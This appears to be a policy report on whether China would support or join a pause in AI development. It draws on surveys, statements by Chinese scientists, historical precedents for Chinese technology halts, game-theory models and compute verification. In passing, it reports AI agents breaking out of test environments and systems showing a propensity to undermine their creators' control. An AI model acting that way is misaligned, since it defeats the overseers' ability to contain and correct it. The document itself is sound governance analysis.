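A year later, *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* (Corvino and Li, 2024) asked 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities whether they would support a "worldwide" pause of six months or more in developing large AI systems. About 35% agreed, 43% disagreed and 21% were neutral or unsure. The question was therefore about a joint halt, though it didn't mention verification. Neither survey asked whether China should stop alone.

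According to Corvino and Li, YouGov asked Americans the same question in 2023 and found 58% to 61% in favour. The research group Rethink Priorities found 51% with a version that mentioned that some technology leaders had signed the letter. Support was clearly higher in these polls of American adults than among the Chinese students, but students at China's two most elite universities may differ from other Chinese people as much as from Americans.

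Only 17% of the students agreed that AI could threaten the human race, so at least half of those who supported a pause must have had other reasons. The largest group chose surveillance or loss of privacy as the AI risk that worried them most. About 85% wanted the Chinese government to regulate AI, and 61% disagreed that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States.

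The answers on regulation and cooperation are the least reliable because they match official policy. The survey was anonymous, but students had to give their WeChat IDs to collect a payment of 3 to 20 yuan. Corvino and Li consider the regulation and cooperation questions politically sensitive, but not the one about a pause. Both surveys are also old, and opinion could have moved either way since DeepSeek's rise and the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments.

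### Does optimism about AI mean opposition to a pause?

General polls find far more enthusiasm for AI in China than in the United States. *Trust in AI far higher in China than West, poll shows* (2025) reports that 87% of Chinese respondents told the polling firm Edelman they trusted AI, compared with 32% of Americans. According to Asterisk's *China’s Last Bus*, Stanford's AI Index for 2026 shows that over 85% of respondents in China see more benefit than harm in AI, compared with under 45% in the United States.

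The South China Morning Post (2026) reported on a University College London survey in which fewer than 10% of Chinese respondents worried that AI would make it harder to find a job. But 96% of these respondents said they used AI at work every week, which suggests they were far from typical of the whole workforce.

Attitudes also depend on the use. In one survey cited in ChinAI's *Artificial Challenged Intelligence*, only 17% of Chinese respondents supported facial recognition by private companies, compared with 30% of Americans. In a 2019 poll on the risks of AI, 20% of Chinese respondents answered "don't know". Asterisk adds that people who lived through the mass layoffs of the 1990s may look optimistic when they are afraid.

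None of these general polls asked about slowing development. Someone who trusts the chatbot on their phone might still want the government to stop a laboratory from building a far more powerful AI.

*Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023) reports a survey in which many Chinese respondents both supported and feared advanced AI. The survey ran from May to July 2021, before ChatGPT, and collected 1,032 valid responses. It defined strong AI as both human-level AI and superintelligence. When asked "Do you think Strong AI should be developed?", 77% said yes, but 68% thought it posed an existential risk to humans. If everyone answered both questions, at least 45% held both views.

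The survey included 63 scholars with honours from leading Chinese AI and computing bodies. Of these, 79% wanted strong AI and 72% saw an existential risk. Support for strong AI was lowest among scholars in the humanities and social sciences, at 64%.

People may have accepted the risk because it seemed remote. The most popular date for the arrival of strong AI was 2050. Zeng and Sun found that 89% chose some date, counting "after 2120" as one. Corvino and Li misread this total when they write that around 90% expected strong AI only after 2120.

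The respondents were also unrepresentative of Chinese researchers. Zeng and Sun spread the link through WeChat and professional bodies, and only 29% of those who answered were AI scholars or developers. They also didn't ask how large the risk was, or whether developers should wait until they could control it. The results show that people can fear AI without opposing its development, but they provide little evidence about support for a slowdown today.

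### Where the leading scientists disagree

China's most prominent AI scientists largely agree that very advanced AI could escape human control. They disagree about whether to slow its development or to work faster on safety.

Zeng has made one of the clearest calls to slow down. In February 2026 he told a People's Daily commentator that it was better to "slow down a bit" and lay a foundation for safety than to risk an irreversible situation. The interview appeared in English in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026). He was warning about superintelligence. He described AGI as a tool with broad prospects, so his position does not rule out the human-level AI that Chinese companies say they want.

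Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua, said at a Shanghai conference in 2024 that AI could become a new species far more powerful than people, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Xi has publicly praised Yao's scientific work.

Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, signed the 2023 pause letter but now emphasises defence more. In a mid-2025 interview, he credited the letter with delaying GPT-5. The newsletter Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* finds this implausible because OpenAI had released several other major models in the meantime. In the interview, Huang also said the right response to a sharp spear was to build stronger shields, not to blunt the spear. His academy has produced little safety research.

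Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, wants AI safety and capability to improve at the same rate. He calls this the "AI-45° Law", after the angle of the line on a graph of one against the other. If capability gets ahead, developers could speed up safety work or hold capability steady until safety catches up. Zhou's laboratory does a lot of safety research, and Logogram describes him as promoting more of it, not a halt. There is no agreed scale for measuring safety or capability, so companies can't yet use the law to decide when to stop.

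Zhang Bo, one of the founders of AI research in China, thinks machines need some freedom to become intelligent, which conflicts with controlling them. He wants to restrict machines that surpass people and to supervise AI research and development as well as use. Such supervision could cover training, which China's current rules don't. Zhang is also chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells AI safeguards, so he has a commercial reason to stress the danger.

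Zeng and Zhang also have different ideas of what safe AI would be like. Zeng hopes superintelligence could develop empathy and moral intuition. Zhang warns of catastrophe if AI develops "subjective consciousness", by which he probably means something like its own goals and the ability to plan for them. They might therefore disagree about when it would be safe to end a pause.

Other advisers oppose a general slowdown. Gao Wen, a member of the national strategic advisory committee on AI, said at a Hong Kong forum in December 2026 that "development is paramount", according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*.

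Logogram points out that many of the scientists' warnings came in Chinese-language speeches to Chinese audiences, which nobody promoted abroad. That makes it less likely that they were telling foreigners what they want to hear, though some may still want to be seen as part of a global class of far-sighted experts. The Party also limits what they can say, so their silence on a unilateral Chinese halt doesn't show that they all reject one.

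Research is better evidence of sincerity than speeches because it takes time and money. Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, a podcast about a July 2026 visit, cites a Concordia AI database in which the number of Chinese AI safety papers rose from a couple a month in 2023 to 50–60 a month. But safety research doesn't require anyone to slow down, and companies can use it to make stronger models easier to sell.

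### What the Chinese signatories asked for

Chinese scientists have signed several international statements on AI risk. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu who is now at Tsinghua, helped found the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring Chinese and Western experts together to draft joint statements.

| Text | What it asks for | Chinese signatories include |
| --- | --- | --- |
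| Pause letter, March 2023 | At least six months without training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Huang Tiejun, Zeng Yi |
| Center for AI Safety statement, May 2023 | Making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | Zeng Yi |
| IDAIS Oxford, October 2023 | Coordinated global action on safety research and governance | Andrew Yao |
| IDAIS Shanghai, 2025 | Alignment and human control of advanced AI | Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin |
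| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A conditional prohibition on developing superintelligence | Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin |
| IDAIS London, April 2026 | Coordinated prevention of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse | Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin |

Only the pause letter and the superintelligence statement call on developers to stop building something. The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* names Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin as signatories.

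The prohibition could last much longer than six months, but it would disrupt current work less than the pause letter would have. It sets no limit on compute or capability, so a company could keep training larger models and deny that any of them was superintelligence.

The IDAIS statements have become more specific about the danger. In Shanghai, signatories said some systems already showed the "capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' control, according to *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. In the London declaration, signatories warned that people with little technical skill would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). They asked for stronger safeguards and better testing, and mentioned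 loss of control as a later challenge.

Signing a statement on AI safety doesn't bind the signatory's employer. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, as a signatory of the statement from the 2024 Venice dialogue. Two years later, Zhipu was raising money for a "fully self-training system".

The signatures do show what the Party tolerates. Yao was still dean of two Tsinghua institutions in June 2026, eight months after news broke that he supported prohibiting superintelligence. The same argument may get a worse reception when American executives make it. China Daily, which published Zeng's interview in February, called their slowdown proposal "self-serving" in September, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*.

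### What Chinese readers see of Western warnings

Western arguments about dangerous AI circulate widely in China, but often without their claims about China itself. For AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026), a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI collected 61 mainland sources that discussed any of four essays:

- "Situational Awareness", by Leopold Aschenbrenner, which argues for an American AI Manhattan Project
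- "Superintelligence Strategy", by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, which argues that states may deter one another from building superintelligence
- "AI 2027", by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, which describes an American-Chinese race
- "The Adolescence of Technology", by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which sets out the main risks of powerful AI.

The study classed 85% of the sources as neutral, meaning they took no position on the essay's claims. It interprets this as serious and sympathetic engagement, but an editor may have published a neutral summary only because they expected the subject to attract readers. Most sources had between 1,000 and 100,000 views. State media and state-backed institutions gave the essays little attention.

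Only 43% of the sources mentioned competition between the United States and China, a central theme of all four essays. It came up in 60% of the sources on "AI 2027" but only 18% of those on Amodei's essay. A financial news site translated nearly all of his essay but left out the paragraph that singled out the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. A headhunting firm's translation replaced the reference to the Party with "large state entities".

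The originals were freely available, and some sources discussed China openly, so the study attributes the omissions mostly to contributors and editors rather than to state orders. Some probably censored themselves, while others may have thought their readers cared more about technology than geopolitics. One Chinese professor who works on AI safety told the host of Cognitive Revolution that "AI 2027" was "too political".

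The omissions matter for a pause because many Chinese readers learn why Americans fear superintelligence but not why they fear China building it first. They may be surprised when the same writers warn about AI and also support chip controls. The study can't show how common this is, since it covers only four essays and includes no survey of readers.

### The scientists' route to officials

Several of the scientists who warn about AI share a platform, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which launched alongside the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Its members include Tsinghua, the laboratories that Huang and Zhou lead, and two bodies under the industry ministry, including CAICT. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) report in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that the association had no publicly identifiable staff or budget of its own as of June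 2025. By comparison, Britain's institute had over 100 staff and £50 million a year.

The association mainly represents China abroad. Its website appeared to exist only in English. Its English name puts "safety" before "development", while its Chinese name reverses the order. Its launch document proposes early warning thresholds for systems that could cause a catastrophe and ways to curb the spread and operation of dangerous models, but not a halt to training them.

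The association has access to officials through the people involved in it. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor, advises the State Council. He chaired an advisory body to the science ministry that published ethical norms in 2021, including the principle that AI should always remain under human control. Fu Ying, who announced the association, is a former vice foreign minister. She said it had government support, but Singer and colleagues couldn't establish what the support was. They think Beijing's main motive was probably to take part in international discussions.

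They also suggest that the group may have influenced Xi. The official summary of the Politburo's April 2025 study session on AI warned of "unprecedented risks" and called for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. The timing fits, but officials could have taken these ideas from other advisers or from foreign governments. Their account does not include Zheng Nanning, the scientist who briefed the session, among the association's leading figures.

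By November 2026, the scientists' most serious warning had appeared in an article in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal. It said that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But the article did not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

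## Technologies Beijing has halted or slowed before

Beijing has stopped or slowed several risky technologies, usually after an accident or scandal made the danger public. The four cases most useful for thinking about an AI pause are new nuclear plants, human gene editing, nuclear tests and driver-assistance systems. They were picked as examples of restraint, so they can show how Beijing stops a technology but not how often it chooses to.

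### New reactors after Fukushima

China began building nine reactors in 2009 and ten in 2010. After the Fukushima accident began in Japan on 11 March 2011, Chinese officials first said it would not affect their plans, according to ENR's *Fallout From Japanese Disaster*. On 16 March the State Council, chaired by Premier Wen Jiabao, suspended approvals for new plants and ordered safety checks at all nuclear projects. No other major nuclear-energy state suspended approvals, according to the Belfer Center's *China’s Nuclear Energy Industry, One Year After Fukushima* (2012).

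The central government had already approved about 34 reactors, 26 of which were under construction, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in China*. Work on those 26 continued during the inspections, and existing plants kept producing power, but the State Council held back four approved units that were due to start construction that year.

Wen ended the suspension in October 2012, after 19 months. World Nuclear News' *China's emerging nuclear power policy* reports that from then on the government would approve only a "small number" of projects a year and only "Generation III" designs, which have stronger safety features. Before the accident, China had planned more than 50 reactors of an older design.

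After the 2011 Fukushima accident, the Chinese government was expected to approve only coastal nuclear plants until 2015, which delayed three inland plants with four planned reactors each. Officials worried that inland plants could pollute rivers or use too much water during droughts. Five years after the accident, the national plan still called only for "preparatory work" on inland plants.

The safety plan put the cost of improvements at 80 billion yuan (about $13 billion) by 2015. Earlier projections for nuclear capacity in 2020 had reached 70 to 80 gigawatts, but the government set a target of 58 gigawatts, which China then missed.

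Fukushima only partly explains this slowdown. In January 2011, two months before the accident, the State Council's research office had warned that provinces and companies were too eager to build. It wanted to limit capacity to 70 gigawatts by 2020 and noted that the nuclear regulator had only 1,000 staff. The accident probably made it easier for leaders to act on these concerns, but they remained interested in nuclear power. The State Council has approved at least ten reactors a year since 2022, according to CSIS's *China’s Nuclear Energy Priorities Under Its 15th Five-Year Plan*.

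### Human gene editing after He Jiankui

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had created the world's first gene-edited babies. Chinese guidelines already prohibited implanting genetically modified research embryos (Library of Congress, 2018), but breaking them was not in itself a crime. A court convicted him of practising medicine illegally, which commentators writing for The Hastings Center called a "ridiculous" way to treat such a case.

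Health officials published draft rules within three months. The rules would have put high-risk clinical work on gene editing under the State Council's oversight, according to The Scientist's *China Proposes New Gene-Editing Regulations*. A later amendment to the criminal law, in force since March 2021, prohibits implanting edited or cloned human embryos, as Sixth Tone's *Can China’s New Criminal Law Deter the Next He Jiankui?* reports. The draft amendment provided for up to seven years in prison.

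In July 2024 the science ministry went further and barred all clinical research on germline editing, which makes changes that descendants can inherit, according to Caixin Global's *China Explicitly Bans Editing DNA of Human Reproductive Cells* (2024). The ministry set no end date, but it left room to change the policy by saying that such work "first" needed more analysis of its risks and benefits.

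The ban did China little harm because no large industry depended on edited babies. Laboratory research on embryos remained legal, and so did gene therapies that don't affect a patient's children. BioEdge reported that He Jiankui opened a laboratory to work on such therapies after his release from prison.

He Jiankui needed only a small team and some cooperative doctors to get around the guidelines. Someone who removes the safeguards from an open-weight model would be about as hard to catch as he was.

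### The end of nuclear testing

China was the last of the five declared nuclear powers to commit publicly to a moratorium on nuclear tests. The Independent reported in June 1996 that China had insisted for a year, despite international criticism, on testing until a comprehensive ban took effect. It had also wanted an exemption for "peaceful" nuclear explosions but dropped that demand that month.

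China tested a nuclear weapon on 8 June 1996 and another on 29 July. The second was its 45th test, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive. That day the government announced a moratorium on nuclear testing, starting on 30 July. It said that it was responding to appeals from countries without nuclear weapons, and that China had already established a "capable and effective" nuclear force. China's ambassador sent the statement to the United Nations in *Letter dated 29 July 1996 from the Permanent Representative of China* (Qin, 1996).

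China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty that September, on the first day it could. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2010) said the government would "continue to promote the ratification". China still hadn't ratified the treaty in October 2025, according to RNA Media's *1996 Moratorium* (2025). The United States hasn't ratified it either, and the treaty has never entered into force.

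Observers disagreed about why China stopped nuclear testing. The 1999 Japan Times opinion article *Chinese nuclear threat is real* mentioned international pressure and Japan's partial suspension of aid. It also suggested that China expected a technical breakthrough that would let it manage without tests. Arnett, writing for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, called China's acceptance of the treaty a "watershed" in its arms control policy. He also pointed out that the treaty doesn't restrict missiles and other delivery systems, and that improving these had become more important than improving warheads.

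These explanations are compatible. Pressure may have decided when China stopped, while the finished test series made stopping affordable.

Other countries could check compliance fairly well from a distance. Australian seismologists detected the July explosion and estimated its yield at one to five kilotons. A much smaller test would be harder to distinguish from a mining blast, so seismology alone can't prove that China has kept its promise since.

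### Driver assistance and robotaxis

On 29 March 2025 a Xiaomi SU7 electric car crashed at high speed, killing three people. It had been in an assisted-driving mode just before the collision, according to ETSC's *China bans public beta testing of automated driving systems* (2025). The driver must supervise such a system at all times.

The industry ministry (MIIT) met nearly 60 carmaker representatives 18 days later. It told them to stop advertising these features as "smart driving" or "autonomous driving", and to get approval before updating the features remotely in cars already sold, according to Free Malaysia Today's *China bans ‘smart, autonomous’ driving terms from car ads* (2025). It also prohibited public beta tests, in which customers try unfinished software on the road. Bloomberg's *China Reining In Smart Driving Tech Weeks After Fatal Crash* (2025) reported that police had just warned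 that executives could go to prison for up to two years over misleading advertisements. At the Shanghai motor show later that month, many companies cut back or dropped their smart-driving displays.

Sales of cars with these systems continued after the crash. By July 2026, when MIIT announced a mandatory safety standard for the systems, 70% of new passenger cars had them, according to Xinhua's *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026). The standard takes effect in January 2027, 21 months after the crash. In the meantime, another car in assisted mode hit a stationary lorry, killing a family of three.

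Carmakers have been selling cars early and adding features month by month, but the new rules require them to validate any update that affects automated control, including with road tests, according to City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability*. Xiaomi was one of 18 carmakers that helped draft the standard for more advanced systems, according to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*.

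Regulators apparently went further with driverless taxis. More than 100 of Baidu's stopped in the streets of Wuhan on 31 March 2026. The government then suspended new licences, so companies couldn't add vehicles or expand to new cities, according to unnamed sources cited in The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. Baidu's Wuhan service also stopped, but its rivals kept their existing services running. In *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports*, Reuters said it could not immediately verify the suspension.

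Chinese officials had resumed issuing robotaxi licences by late July, after a safety review, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). They had also frozen approvals for several months in late 2024, when Wuhan residents feared robotaxis would take taxi drivers' jobs.

### How the cases compare with AGI

The table scores each case on four features that would matter for a halt to AGI development. The last row covers a halt by China alone.

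| Technology | Visible accident first? | Would a rival gain from the halt? | Could outsiders check compliance? | Central to growth or defence? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New reactors | Yes, in Japan | Hardly | Yes, plants are large | Growth |
| Gene-edited babies | Yes, a scandal | Hardly | Poorly | No |
| Nuclear tests | No | Yes, but rivals had already stopped | Yes, except for very small tests | Defence |
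| Driver assistance | Yes | Hardly, as foreign cars sold in China face the same rules | Yes, for cars on sale | Growth |
| Robotaxi licences | Yes, an outage | Somewhat, if the freeze lasted | Yes | Growth, in future |
| AGI, with China stopping alone | No disaster so far | Yes | Partly, with access to data centres | Both |

None of the precedents resembles AGI on all four features. The reactor case is the most similar in economic importance, and the test moratorium is the most similar in military rivalry.

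These cases are good evidence that the party-state can stop an industry quickly when companies need its permission for the next step. A power company can't build a reactor without approval, and a robotaxi company can't expand without licences. AI developers need no such permit to train a model, so Beijing would have to create one or give direct orders. But only a few companies train frontier models, and they need large data centres, so such orders would probably be easier to enforce than the rules on gene editing were.

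In each case, Beijing also left much of the activity alone. Builders finished reactors, scientists kept studying embryos, the PLA kept its warheads and dealers kept selling cars. If Beijing handled AI the same way, it might block new training runs above some size but let companies finish current ones and keep selling existing models. This might not reduce the risk much if it came from one of the runs already under way.

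The need for an accident is a more serious problem. Beijing responded to Fukushima within five days, which was fast, but that accident happened in another country and China's own reactors were still under control. A loss of control over AI might not leave time to respond. A smaller incident could give Beijing a reason to act before that happens, as the Wuhan outage did with robotaxis.

### Where Beijing pressed on

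In 1986, China went ahead with its nuclear plant at Daya Bay, near Hong Kong, despite public protest and the Chernobyl disaster that year. The minister for the nuclear industry said the government "has not changed and will not change its decision", according to the Wikipedia article *Nuclear power in China*. China had no commercial nuclear plants in operation at the time. By 2011 it had more than a dozen reactors and could delay new ones without reducing its existing power supply.

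Coal is a larger counter-example. The World Bank put China's economic losses from pollution at almost 6% of GDP, according to the World Nuclear Association, and burning coal caused much of that pollution. In January 2013 the level of fine particles in Beijing's air reached about 40 times the World Health Organization's guideline. The premier declared a "war on pollution" in 2014, and planners later cancelled or postponed about 150 gigawatts of coal projects. Beijing reduced the harm but wouldn't give up a fuel the economy relied on, and coal still generated 61% of China's electricity in 2023.

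These two cases are hand-picked as well. A fairer study would list technologies known to be seriously dangerous before checking what Beijing did about them, then record every outcome. It would probably find many more cases like coal, because governments everywhere tend to tolerate harm from industries they depend on. General AI could become such an industry in China.

### Restraint when a rival is ahead

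Only the nuclear test moratorium involved military rivalry. The United States had carried out more than 1,000 tests by then, so China accepted a ban that preserved a large American lead in test data. This is the best precedent for China agreeing to stop while it is behind. The ban applied to everyone, and other countries could detect most violations.

But China kept testing for a year while critics urged it to stop, and it joined the moratorium only when it thought its weapons were good enough. If China treated AI the same way, it would continue development during an American pause and join only once it had caught up or had what it needed.

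It is also unclear what level of AI capability would be "good enough" for China. A country can deter an attack with far fewer warheads than its enemy has, so China could stop nuclear testing without matching the United States. A similar level might exist for AI if China only needed models that could defend its networks and run its factories. But if a small lead in AI could grow quickly through recursive self-improvement, no fixed level of capability would be safe, and the nuclear precedent would be much less informative.

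The robotaxi freezes are weaker evidence on this point. Beijing held Chinese companies back for several months in 2024 and about three months in 2026, even though they compete with the American company Waymo. However, they were already among the leaders, and a short delay to new licences at home gave Waymo little advantage. None of these precedents shows Beijing giving up a strategically important technology on its own while a rival that was ahead kept developing it.

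## What game theory predicts for the country that is behind

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. It can show what China would have to believe about the dangers of AI, and about American cheating, before a pause became its best choice. If a pause would lock in the American lead, China would need to see more danger in racing than the United States does before it preferred to pause. Game theory can't show what Beijing wants, because the modeller has to supply the payoffs, meaning the value each country puts on each outcome.

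### Why a close race is more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so taking care slows a team down. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails, everyone suffers a disaster.

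Success is worth 1 to the winner and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.3, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3, which gives it an expected payoff of about 0.3. Letting the leader win also gives the follower 0.3 (0.6 × 0.5), so it has no reason to undercut the leader. If the leader were any more careful, the follower would gain by undercutting it.

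The leader's safety level is therefore its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. In this example, the risk of disaster is 40%. If the follower narrowed the gap to 0.1, the leader would cut its safety level to 0.2 and the risk would rise to 80%. A country that is catching up can make the race more dangerous even if it never wins.

Information about capabilities can also add to the danger. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the risk is 50% if no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and 67% if every team knows them all. But Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust an agreement needs. The teams in their model can't decide to stop, so it can't show when a pause would hold.

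### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

In a prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing no matter what the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. An agreement to pause fails because each country gains by breaking it.

In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag if the other will stay, but goes after a rabbit if the other is likely to leave. If AI development is like this, a pause can last once each side trusts the other to keep it, but a race can also last because neither side wants to stop alone.

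*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) shows how the same race can be either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. Two countries choose between normal and accelerated development, and one of them gets AGI first. Suppose being first is worth 10, being second is worth 2, and accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 80%. The expected gain from accelerating is then 0.3 × (10 − 2), or 2.4. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if the added danger lowers each country's expected payoff by less than 2.4, and a stag hunt if it lowers it by more.

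In a longer version of the game, the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives, and earn returns from ordinary AI in the meantime. Restraint is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to come soon and normal development yields higher returns than acceleration. That could be true for China, because chips used for frontier research aren't available to factories and hospitals.

### A worked game

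This example uses invented numbers, not estimates of the real danger. Winning alone is worth V = 10, a catastrophe is a loss of L = 100 for each side, and a country that races alone causes a catastrophe with probability q. Racing while the other side pauses is therefore worth V − qL. A country keeps to a mutual pause if its payoff from the pause, S, is at least that much.

The United States gets S = 6 because the pause preserves its lead, so it keeps to the pause if 6 ≥ 10 − 100q, or q ≥ 4%. China gets only S = 1 because the pause locks in its lag, so it keeps to the pause only if 1 ≥ 10 − 100q, or q ≥ 9%. If both countries put the danger, q, at 6%, the United States would keep to the pause and China would be tempted to break it.

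In the LessWrong post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a philosophy teacher makes a similar calculation. The threshold is 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if doom is 99 times as bad. The worked game also has a ratio of nine, since winning is worth 10 and a winner that causes a catastrophe ends up with 10 − 100 = −90. The post's 10% threshold is slightly higher than the game's because a mutual pause in the post is worth nothing to either side.

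So far China has been certain that the United States would comply. Now let q be 12%, and let the risk be 16% if both race. Being left behind costs 5, and a race between the two is worth 5 to each before counting the risk. China's payoffs are:

| | US pauses | US races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China pauses | 1 | −5 − 12 = −17 |
| China races | 10 − 12 = −2 | 5 − 16 = −11 |

This game is a stag hunt. China prefers to pause if the United States pauses. If the United States races, China prefers to race too, because pausing alone would lower its payoff from −11 to −17.

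Let c be the probability that the United States cheats:

- If China pauses, it expects 1 × (1 − c) − 17c = 1 − 18c.
- If China races, it expects −2 × (1 − c) − 11c = −2 − 9c.
- China pauses if 1 − 18c ≥ −2 − 9c, which simplifies to 3 ≥ 9c.

China therefore pauses only if it puts the chance of American cheating at one third or less. The United States has the same payoffs except for a higher S, the payoff from pausing while the other side cheats, so it would pause even if it put the chance of Chinese cheating as high as 57%.

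The chance of cheating that China would accept depends heavily on how much it would lose by being left behind. If the loss were 0, because China could quickly copy the winner's model, it would accept a 75% chance. If the loss were 20, because the winner could dominate China militarily, it would accept only 12.5%.

### Which kind of pause would suit China?

The payoff from pausing depends on the terms of the agreement. The case above assumes a freeze at present levels. If Washington also kept its chip controls, China would give up its chance to build better models and still lack chips to run the ones it had. Its payoff might fall to −1 while the American payoff rose to 7. If the United States shared some of the benefits, for instance by giving Chinese hospitals and factories access to its best models, both payoffs might be 4.

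| Proposal | Lowest q at which the US keeps to it | Lowest q at which China keeps to it | Highest chance of US cheating China accepts, if q is 12% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Freeze at present levels | 4% | 9% | 33% |
| Pause with chip controls kept | 3% | 11% | 14% |
| Pause with shared benefits | 6% | 6% | 50% |

American negotiators might prefer the pause with chip controls, but it is the version China would be most likely to reject or break. Sharing benefits would give China more reason to keep the agreement, but China could use any chips it received to train models if the agreement collapsed. Washington could reduce that risk by delivering the chips in instalments or by offering access to models that run outside China instead.

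Another option is to cap AI capabilities somewhat above those of today's best models, which would let China catch up before it stopped. That would fit its approach to nuclear testing. It joined the moratorium only after finishing the tests it wanted. But the cap would be useless if models became dangerous before reaching it.

### What inspectors could and couldn't check

Large training runs need a lot of equipment. A training run of 10²⁶ calculations, one of the thresholds in China's draft export controls, would take about 29,000 Nvidia H100 chips 100 days, running at 40% of their top speed. With servers and cooling, the chips would draw roughly 40 megawatts.

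Satellites can spot the buildings and cooling equipment of a large data centre, and electricity records can show how much power it uses. Inspectors could compare the chips they find on site with chip makers' sales records. A count would be less reliable for smuggled chips, or for Chinese chips made before the agreement.

It is harder to tell what the chips are being used for, because a data centre that serves millions of customers can look much like one that trains a new model. Inspectors would need computing logs, copies of a model saved at different stages of training, or chips that record their own use. A company could also split a training run among several sites to keep each below the reporting limit.

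Researchers could keep improving algorithms during a pause, and inspectors have no good way to monitor that work. Each improvement would reduce the chips and power a secret run needs. If the compute needed for a given model halved every year, the run described above would need about 3,600 chips and 5 megawatts after three years. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect such improvements eventually to let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware (*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). A compute cap would therefore have to fall over time, and even then it might stop working after some years.

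China would also need stricter checks on the United States than the United States would need on China. If American companies had ten times as much compute as Chinese ones, 5% of American compute would equal half of China's total. If the United States hid or miscounted even a small share of its compute, that share could be enough for a frontier project.

Good inspection can support a pause even when the danger alone isn't enough. Suppose q is only 5%, and the risk if both race is 9%. China would get 5 from racing alone and 1 from pausing. But if inspectors caught it and the United States resumed racing, China would get 5 − 9 = −4. A 45% chance of being caught early would therefore make cheating worse than pausing. Abraham and colleagues likewise find that the threat of retaliation works only if countries can detect violations.

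Proposals for enforcement are less developed than those for inspection. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) finds few concrete ones and suggests severe economic sanctions as a starting point. The United States already restricts chip sales to China, so it has used part of that threat.

### The argument against racing

The strategic case for racing usually assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that this assumption, combined with the assumption that states put survival first, is also a reason not to race. A state that expected to be at a rival's mercy might attack before the rival built superintelligence. A race would also make loss of control more likely and could undermine liberal democracy. The paper concludes that the countries face a trust dilemma, also called a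 stag hunt.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that technical safety work can't remove all the dangers. A model that did exactly what its owners wanted could still help them seize power, or could alarm a rival enough to start a war. Safety tests are also of little use if competition keeps a developer from stopping after a bad result. They doubt that winning would bring lasting dominance, because a rival only slightly behind could steal the leading model or sabotage the data centre running it.

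Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers need advanced models to study, and that such models could do some of the research. A slowdown might therefore delay safety as much as capability. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that a race leaves less time to study each generation of models before the next arrives.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" argues instead that the United States should build a large lead and, if necessary, use part of that lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues object that this works only if China does not attack while it falls behind and Washington cares enough about safety to slow down later. The plan also gives China no reason to pause now, since China would have to trust an unrestrained United States.

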